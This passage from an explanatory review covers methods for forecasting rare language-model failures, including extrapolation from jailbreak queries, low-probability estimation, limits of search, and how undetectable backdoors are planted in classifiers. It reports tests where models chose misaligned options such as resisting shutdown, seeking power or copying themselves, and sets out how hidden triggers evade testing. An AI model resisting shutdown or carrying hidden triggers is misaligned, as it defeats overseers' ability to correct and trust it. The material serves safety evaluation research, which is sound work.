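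For example, suppose we estimate from a test that the one-in-100 score is −1.5 and the one-in-1,000 score is −1.0. The score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, so a ≈ −4.6 and b ≈ −11.5.

| Queries (n) | Score q(n) | Elicitation probability Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 | test |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 | test |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 | forecast |
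| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 | forecast |

With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.99, and the formula wouldn't reproduce even the two measured values.

The same line gives the behavior frequency. An elicitation probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about one query in 540,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for common levels and the line for rarer ones.

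The worst query can exceed the forecast. By definition, each query has a one-in-n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that at least one of n queries does is again about 63%. In the example, the worst of 100,000 queries will probably have an elicitation probability above 0.37. If the line is exactly right, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.59.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and handling nine dangerous biological agents. For each of the 19, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the information. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

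The table compares the forecasting method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. It shows average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
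| Behavior frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A developer can expect most forecasts to be useful and an occasional one to be very wrong, but cannot tell which ones are wrong.

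Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would do so 50% of the time. For the reason given above, a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would do so about 63% of the time. The method's rate is well below both figures, so it tends to forecast too much risk.

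In most of these tests, the researchers wrote one short harmful answer for each substance and used the probability that the model would give exactly that answer, or the key word in it, as a proxy for harm. They could calculate this probability without sampling any replies, but it doesn't count replies that give the same information in other words, a limitation that Angell and colleagues criticize.

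In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest elicitation probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the worst query's probability rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and a reply containing the key word may not give useful instructions.

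In the tests of misaligned actions, which involved no attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The same model, given these prompts, then answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. The 107 questions covered seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

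Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the baseline was slightly better, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.07. A model's choices on short synthetic questions may also be weak evidence of what it does when it can act freely.

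### Do test queries resemble real ones?

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one large set at random, which a developer can't do with queries that users haven't sent yet. Pernice and Aranguri add in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect how the harmfulness of prompts varies within a dataset more than it reflects the model's outputs. If so, queries written differently could produce a different line for the same model.

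Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found a similar dependence with another method. They estimated how often prompts cause very long or repetitive replies by setting a series of rising severity levels and multiplying together the shares of prompts that passed each one. The prompts were randomly generated strings of tokens. The results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in real use.

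Evidence from OpenAI suggests that ordinary traffic changes slowly enough for some forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations between the two releases would by itself have made the predicted rates wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the live system caused larger errors. For example, the model sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

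This result supports using past conversations as test queries, but only for failures common enough to appear in a sample of those conversations. Extrapolation is meant to cover rarer failures, but that requires traffic to stay similar even among the rarest queries, which this study couldn't check.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who send queries from a fixed distribution, whatever the model replies. Rewording alone can greatly change the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the most effective wording raised the estimated probability on Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

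### How far can the line go?

The longest forecasts went from 100 queries to 90,000, almost three orders of magnitude. With tests of 1,000 queries, the average error barely grew as deployment size rose from 10,000 to 90,000 queries, staying between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to such scales but did not test it there, because checking the result would require millions or billions of queries.

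Such an extrapolation relies on the ten highest scores, which span only about one order of magnitude in rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, they run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. A larger test reaches rarer levels, but the span is the same. Small errors in the slope can therefore change the forecast noticeably. If the one-in-1,000 score in the earlier example were −0.9 or −1.1 instead of −1.0, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.48 or 0.26 instead of 0.37.

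Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee a straight line either. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution also belongs to the theory's Gumbel family, although its log survival function curves downward. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by treating trying more queries as a kind of optimization similar to training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only data can show whether it holds for a given behavior.

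Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error of a forecast into three parts:

forecast score − actual highest score ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from the random choice of queries. With ten points, it tends to make forecasts too high, partly because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event when it is typically rarer. This probably explains part of the excess risk in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. C comes from curvature in the tail and can be positive or negative. G arises when later queries include a rare, risky kind that the test missed, and it is never negative.

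G matters most for finding failure regions. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the queries. A test of 44 queries had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 queries had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test misses them, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary attacks, and the line fitted to those scores describes only ordinary attacks. A better way of fitting the line can't solve this, because the test has no information about the optimized attacks.

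### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts can also be too low for natural prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on user prompts flagged as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true highest failure probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

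This was a demanding test because each forecast used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the total. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts, and their results improved with larger tests. Still, a developer who relied on the method to overestimate, as it usually does, would have been wrong about all eleven models.

On other measures, the forecasts erred in the opposite direction. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to predict the highest score among 50,000, their forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures, including reply length and a toxicity rating. They suspect that some of these measures have an upper limit that the fitted line exceeds. Fitting the line to more points didn't reliably help. Going from 10 to 500 turned overestimates of reply length into underestimates and made overestimates on another measure about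 six times larger.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line fitted to the results of a small test predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In a game where attackers try to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords, and the model also leaked passwords much less. On toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempt made the models unusable, with most replies consisting of asterisks. A gentler version kept the model usable and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

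However, training needs large sets of queries that already include the rare kinds. The test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as training. The procedure can make known rare risks easier to forecast from later small tests, but it has not been shown to work for kinds of failure missing from the training queries.

### Measuring the close calls more cheaply

A forecast based on sampled replies requires good estimates of small elicitation probabilities. Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, and most of it goes to queries that won't be among the top ten. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that look safe.

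Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the target model altered to be less safe, and reweight its harmful replies as in the Transluce method described earlier. Their estimates were close to those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe copy in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate back to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, this identified the requests with rare failures using up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. Both methods need more access to a model than a commercial service usually gives. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates for single queries could be inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

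Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst query in a new set, and the predictions closely matched the results. But the test was easy. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%, so the new set was only 2.3 times as large. Since each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request must have appeared on both sides of the split. More accurate elicitation probabilities should improve forecasts, but this experiment doesn't show that they help when the new set is much larger or contains new kinds of request.

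### Forecasting and searching

Adaptive search optimizes for failures directly. Jones and colleagues argue that this can mislead a developer in two ways. The search may find a query so strange that no user would send it, which makes the model look more dangerous in practice than it is. It may also miss a failure that users will encounter, because it gets stuck or looks at the wrong kind of input. A forecast avoids the first problem by weighting queries by how often they occur, as long as the test distribution is right. It also doesn't need an optimizer to find the worst query, though it assumes that the tail stays straight. Since the two methods rely on different assumptions, Jones and colleagues recommend weighing both when deciding whether to release a model.

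A forecast can also help direct a search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can generate attacks with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. Using 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, they forecast which would find the query with the highest elicitation probability within the budget. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In many of the other settings, the models found almost equally effective queries, so a wrong choice made little difference.

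In the worked example, a developer would learn from the forecast that about one query in 100,000 fails at least 37% of the time, but not its wording, its topic or whether it resembles other risky queries. The ten queries behind the forecast are natural starting points for an adaptive search, which should work if the worst queries are more extreme versions of those ten. If the worst queries belong to a separate region that the test never sampled, the search will start in the wrong place, and the forecast will probably also be too low.

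## Can the chance of a failure be estimated when no test has triggered it?

The forecasts in the last section rely on close calls, queries that usually pass but occasionally fail. A model that always chooses its most likely next word gives the same reply to a query every time, so each query either always passes or always fails. If a thousand queries pass, there are no close calls to extrapolate from. *Low probability estimation* is the problem of estimating the failure rate anyway. As Wu and Hilton define it, a tester has a model M, an input distribution D and a property C that a program can check in the output, and wants to know

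Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling.

A tester can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure without ever finding an input that causes it. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives an example in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a particular string of bits, but because the outputs look random, a random text should produce that string with a probability of about 2^-256.

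### Sampling where failures are more common

*Importance sampling*, the reweighting that Angell and colleagues applied to a model's replies, also works for inputs. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q is a distribution that makes failures more common, then

Pr[failure] = E[ (p(x) / q(x)) × F(x) ], with x drawn from q,

where F(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise.

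Suppose an input consists of three words, each drawn at random from a list of 100, and the model fails only on "red cold lamp". The true failure probability is one in a million. The tester chooses a q that puts each of these words in its place half the time, so one draw in eight is the failing input. Its weight is its true probability divided by its probability under q, which is 10^-6 / (1/8), or 8 × 10^-6. In 1,000 draws, about 125 fail, so the estimate is about 125 × 8 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-6, which matches the true probability.

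Now suppose the model also fails on "blue warm desk", which doubles the true probability. Under q, this input appears about once in 7.8 million draws, so the estimate will almost certainly stay at one in a million. In the rare run that includes it, the estimate will be nearly 4,000 times too high. The formula gives the right answer on average over many runs, but a typical run misses any kind of failure that q doesn't cover. If q covers none of the failing inputs, every term in the average is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

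Wu and Hilton tested two ways of constructing q. In their experiments, the model fails if its next token (a word or part of one) is a particular target token t. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit.

The gradient version treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much a token in position i would raise the logit of t on average, which gives a score s_i, and then draws tokens with probability

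q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) × e^(s_i(x_i)/T).

A lower value of T favors high-scoring tokens more strongly. This version can't represent combinations of tokens. For example, if the logit of t is high only when the last two input tokens are the same, no single token raises it by itself.

The random-walk version scores the whole input at once, using the target's logit M_t(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can sample this distribution directly, so the software moves from one input to the next. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Markov chain Monte Carlo rule that Ribeiro and Lundberg compared to AdaTest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. The estimate therefore relies on much the same kind of search as an attack and fails in the same cases.

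### Extrapolating from activations

A model's internal numbers change during a test even if its output never does. Just before choosing a token, a transformer (the standard type of language model) represents the input as a list of activations, which determine every token's logit, or score. A tester can use the logits to see how close the target token came to having the highest score.

The simplest method records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit for each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the chance that the gap closes. Wu and Hilton used this as a baseline.

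The main method of *activation extrapolation* splits each activation vector into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along one direction, chosen so that a relatively short move along it makes the model output the target token, and b is the rest. The split makes a and b uncorrelated across the n sampled inputs. The method then assumes they are also independent and pairs every observed a with every observed b, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones. The estimated probability is the share of these synthetic samples for which the model would output the target token.

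For example, suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large. In 1,000 samples, a is large enough in ten and b is large enough in ten others, so the target never wins. Pairing every a with every b gives a million combinations. Both values are large enough in 10 × 10 = 100 of them, so the estimate is one in 10,000. The software avoids checking every combination by sorting the values of a and calculating, for each b, which of them would make the target win.

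The method's main weakness is its assumption that a and b are independent, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The estimate will be too low if large values of a and b tend to occur together, and too high if they never do. The method also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the outcome. Recombining the samples adds little when the outcome depends almost entirely on a.

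### How Wu and Hilton compared the methods

Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal digits, random English words, Python code fragments ending in a colon, and strings of capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed". Each token was independent of the others. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

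Each method could use about as much computation as 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. With that budget, direct sampling would have less than a 1% chance of producing a token with a probability of 10^-7.

Scoring the estimates requires care, because an error of 10^-6 is trivial if the true probability is 10^-2 and enormous if it is 10^-9. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

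r − ln r − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates x through a curve, ax^c + b, whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than the normal-distribution baseline. The baseline barely improved on giving every token the same estimate. The gradient version of importance sampling did best on the smaller models, and the random walk version did best on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which the gradient version can't represent.

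This result is less useful in practice because it depends on a fitted curve. The curve replaces an estimate of zero with a plausible small number, but fitting it requires true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have for an unknown failure.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu drop the fitted curve and add *multilevel splitting*. Like the rising severity levels that Eshra and colleagues used, it replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next. The chance of passing all nine thresholds is then (1/10)^9, or one in a billion, if there are nine. A tester can estimate each step from a few thousand samples, whereas estimating the final probability directly would take many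 billions.

Parulekar and Liu score each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from real inputs and set a threshold that about 40% of them pass.
2. Discard the others and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. Without these moves, the population would consist of identical copies.
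4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that passed.

With 40% passing each round, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The moves are possible because activations can change by tiny amounts, whereas text can only change by whole tokens. But the moves make the method slow, and one estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as it does with activation extrapolation.

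The random steps also need a rule for which activations are plausible, since otherwise they could drift to values that no input produces. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to 65,536 real activations and have the steps follow it. The method therefore estimates the chance of failure under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the true one. The steps can still end at activations that don't correspond to any text.

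The fit matters most in the tails, where there is little data. The default is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more common. On the hexadecimal inputs, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% when a normal distribution was used. Each percentage comes from only 12 target tokens, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance. On the English and Python inputs, the choice of distribution made little difference. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities would have trouble telling whether the choice matters for their inputs.

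### The ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu also propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

They then rescale it so that the same relative error gives about the same loss for any true probability. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gives nearly five times the loss of the high one. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

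The table shows average losses on the benchmark that Wu and Hilton created, where lower is better.

| Method | Layers | Loss, equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Loss, underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, gradients | 1 | 225 | 83,800 |
| | 2 | 443 | 338,000 |
| | 4 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1 | 456 | 312,000 |
| | 2 | 453 | 285,000 |
| | 4 | 380 | 279,000 |
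| Activation extrapolation | 1 | 67 | 8 |
| | 2 | 54 | 2,017 |
| | 4 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 1 | 17 | 670 |
| | 2 | 51 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 28 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, multilevel splitting did best, though it was nearly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates more, activation extrapolation did best on all three models. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the second loss penalizes this only lightly. Multilevel splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low.

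Importance sampling went from first place to last because, without the fitted curve, its frequent estimates of zero are penalized in full. With equal penalties, an estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of 10^-5 receives a penalty of about 3,400. That figure depends on the choice of ε, so the direction of the gap in the table is more meaningful than its size. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for activation extrapolation, which improved that method's results.

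None of these estimates is precise. With equal penalties, the best average loss was 17. That would result if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, though a few very bad estimates could also produce it. The true probabilities are uncertain too, because a token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 inputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, multilevel splitting no longer did better than activation extrapolation on at least one model, even with equal penalties.

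The penalty for errors should depend on how a developer will use the estimate. Before releasing a model, a developer may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, since missing a severe failure is worse than investigating a false alarm. To decide which of many risks to fix first, the developer needs estimates that are close to the truth, because an overestimate can lead them to fix the wrong risk first. Multiplying every estimate from multilevel splitting by ten would make underestimates less common, but an estimate that was a thousand times too low would still be a hundred times too low.

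### What could a developer do with such an estimate?

The main argument for this research is that estimates based on activations don't require finding an input that triggers the failure. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would find nothing wrong. But if the tester drew inputs from a distribution broad enough to include, with small probability, a convincing sign that it is 2032, a good estimate would be above zero even if no sampled input contained that sign.

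A developer could then train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, as developers already do after red-teaming. The Alignment Research Center points out that activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any form of red-teaming. Training the model to lower this method's estimates might therefore reduce failures that no search can find.

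Training could also lower the estimate without making the model safer. The estimate assumes that a and b are independent, so if the model started producing large values of both together, for instance, its failure rate could rise while the estimate stayed the same. Some triggers are too unlikely, under any distribution a tester could write, for this method to help. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret string of 20 random letters, a random 20-letter string would match it about once in 2 × 10^28 attempts. A correct estimate would be so close to zero that training on it would have almost no effect.

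Like the forecasts in the last section, activation extrapolation doesn't show which queries fail, but importance sampling, when it succeeds, produces failing inputs that people can read, group and describe.

The experiments are also far from realistic. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and a failure meant outputting a single target token. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a developer worried about one token could block it. The definition is broader, because C can be any program, including a second language model that checks whether code contains a bug. But the methods based on activations use a direct formula for when the model outputs the target token, and no such formula exists for a long reply.

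### Estimating without running any inputs

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since pursued the approach in a simpler setting. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic neural networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts from the mean and covariances of the inputs and calculates the corresponding statistics after each layer, without running any inputs through the network. It also calculates higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

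To test it on rare events, they estimated how often one output of a network 256 units wide would exceed 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that much computation, direct sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below 1/5,695. The method had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower than that threshold. It did better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

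Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, since a program can calculate how each weight affects the estimates. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is only known to be accurate for random weights and training makes the weights less random. Accuracy also falls with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version they tested did worse than sampling. They list trained networks and real-world inputs, which a tester knows only through examples, as open problems.

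### Larger models and longer replies

Work on larger language models has mostly estimated the elicitation probability of a fixed query, so the randomness comes from the model's choice of words instead of from the input. Angell and colleagues did this for models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. To create the unsafe version of a model, they find a direction in its activations that separates harmful replies from harmless ones, and push the activations that way as the model writes. In some settings, the unsafe version writes only the beginning of the reply and the original model finishes it, which keeps the weights p/q from becoming extreme. With 500 replies, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies sampled directly from the original model would include at least one failure only about 5% of the time.

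Their method needs examples of harmful replies, which are hard to collect if the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid needing these examples by adjusting the model's parameters to raise a smooth score that serves as a proxy for the failure. As in the three-word example, the altered model may learn to produce one kind of failure and miss the others. During training, they monitor how uneven the weights p/q are, and keep the altered model closer to the original when a few replies dominate the estimate. This monitoring can't reveal a kind of failure that the altered model never produces.

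They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10^-9, using GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on certain tokens appearing, with probabilities of 10^-7 to 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random walk through complete replies. In tests by Yang and colleagues, that approach found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5, probably because small changes to a reply seldom lead to an isolated failure.

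*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to multilevel splitting, but applies it to partly written replies and leaves the model unaltered. Suppose the model begins 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, the software groups them by the model's internal activations, and two look risky. It then continues 50 copies of the risky beginnings and 50 of the others. The two risky replies had a total weight of 0.02, so each of their 50 copies gets a weight of 0.0004. If five of these copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated chance of failure is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

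Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software groups the replies, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. The developer can also reuse the same replies after changing the definition of a failure, whereas an altered model trained to produce failures under the old definition may rarely produce the new kind. The method was more efficient than direct sampling on both small and large modern models. But if none of the finished replies fails, the estimate is still zero.

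Because these methods start from a chosen query, a developer still needs to know which queries to try. Suppose a model gives harmful advice only when a user mentions a particular medicine. The developer could estimate the elicitation probability to within a few percent on queries about other medicines and still learn nothing about this failure. Wu and Hilton included the choice of input in the probability, which would cover such a case, but their methods have been tested only on small models and artificial inputs.

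## Which failures does search miss even when they are there?

The last section ended with a model that gives harmful advice only when a user mentions a particular medicine. If it answers all other queries exactly as a safe model would, those replies give no hint of which medicine to try. A short proof shows that for failures like this, no method that only sends queries can do much better than random testing. Other failures affect the replies to nearby queries, but a tester can still overlook the signs. To measure how often this happens, researchers deliberately train a flaw, called a *planted behavior*, into a model and check whether a search finds it.

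### A limit on every search that only sends queries

Suppose the failure region contains a share p of all queries and could be anywhere, so each query has probability p of being in it. Outside the region, the target model replies exactly as a flawless model would. The tester can use any strategy, including choosing each query based on all earlier replies.

Until the first failure, every reply is one that the flawless model would have given, so the replies don't depend on where the region is. The tester chooses queries based on those replies, so the choices don't depend on it either. Up to the first failure, the tester is therefore working through a fixed list of queries x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, which we could write down in advance by running the same strategy on the flawless model. The chance that at least one query on this list belongs to the region is at most the sum of the individual chances:

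Pr[a failure within n tests] ≤ p + p + … + p = np.

A strategy that makes random choices picks one such list at random. The bound holds for every list, so it also holds on average.

The tester therefore needs at least 1/(2p) tests for an even chance of finding the region. If p is one in a million, that is 500,000 tests. Random testing needs about 693,000, so the best possible strategy saves only about 28%, just by never searching the same area twice.

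A tester can do better only when one of the proof's assumptions is false. One assumption is that the region could be anywhere. A tester model with information about how language models tend to fail might produce fifty guesses about the region's topic, each with a 1% chance of being right. Fifty tests would then find the region half the time, even if each topic made up only one query in a million.

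The other assumption is that passing queries give no hint of where the failures are. In the AdaTest search for misread restaurant reviews, however, the tester could tell from the classifier's rising score which kind of sentence to try next.

### Five words from a list of 10,000

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query begins with five particular words in the right order, each from a list of 10,000. There are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, combinations. Without hints, a search would have to try them one by one, which would take about 1,600 years on average at a billion tests per second.

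Suppose the tester has a failure score that rises whenever one more word is correct. They can try all 10,000 words in the first position, keep the one that raises the score, and move on to the second position. The table shows the maximum number of tests this could take, along with an intermediate case.

| When the score rises | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
| After each correct word | 50,000 |
| Once the first two words are both correct, then after each further word | about 100 million |
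| Only when all five words are correct | 10²⁰ |

The amount of search needed to find a failure depends mostly on how many words must be correct together before the score changes. The change must also be large enough to measure, which is why tester models trained by reinforcement learning struggle when failures are too rare to earn a reward.

The proof doesn't apply to someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights determine every reply, so in principle they contain all the information needed to find the failure region. Activation-based estimates are an attempt to use some of it. But extracting this information may take more computation than anyone has.

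### Backdoors that only a key can open

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a model with failures that no feasible search will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the requested amount.

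The dishonest company runs a training procedure that returns both a classifier and a key. A second procedure uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. Such inputs must be extremely rare under the ordinary query distribution, or the classifier would be noticeably less accurate.

The meaning of "undetectable" depends on the tester's access. For a tester who can only send queries, it means no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. For a tester who has the weights, it means no efficient algorithm can tell whether the classifier came from the honest training procedure or the dishonest one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

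The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Almost no input contains a valid signature, so the classifier nearly always answers as before. When the signature is valid, the checker changes the answer.

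Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide this checker, so a developer who reads the weights might notice it. The developer could then know that a failure region exists but have no feasible way to find a single query in it, because that would require forging a signature. Collecting examples of the failure wouldn't help, since seeing many valid signatures doesn't allow anyone to sign a new message.

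The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights. It applies to a simple type of network whose answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer follows the same steps but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Because of this pattern, adding the key to x changes every gᵢ·x by an integer plus about one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

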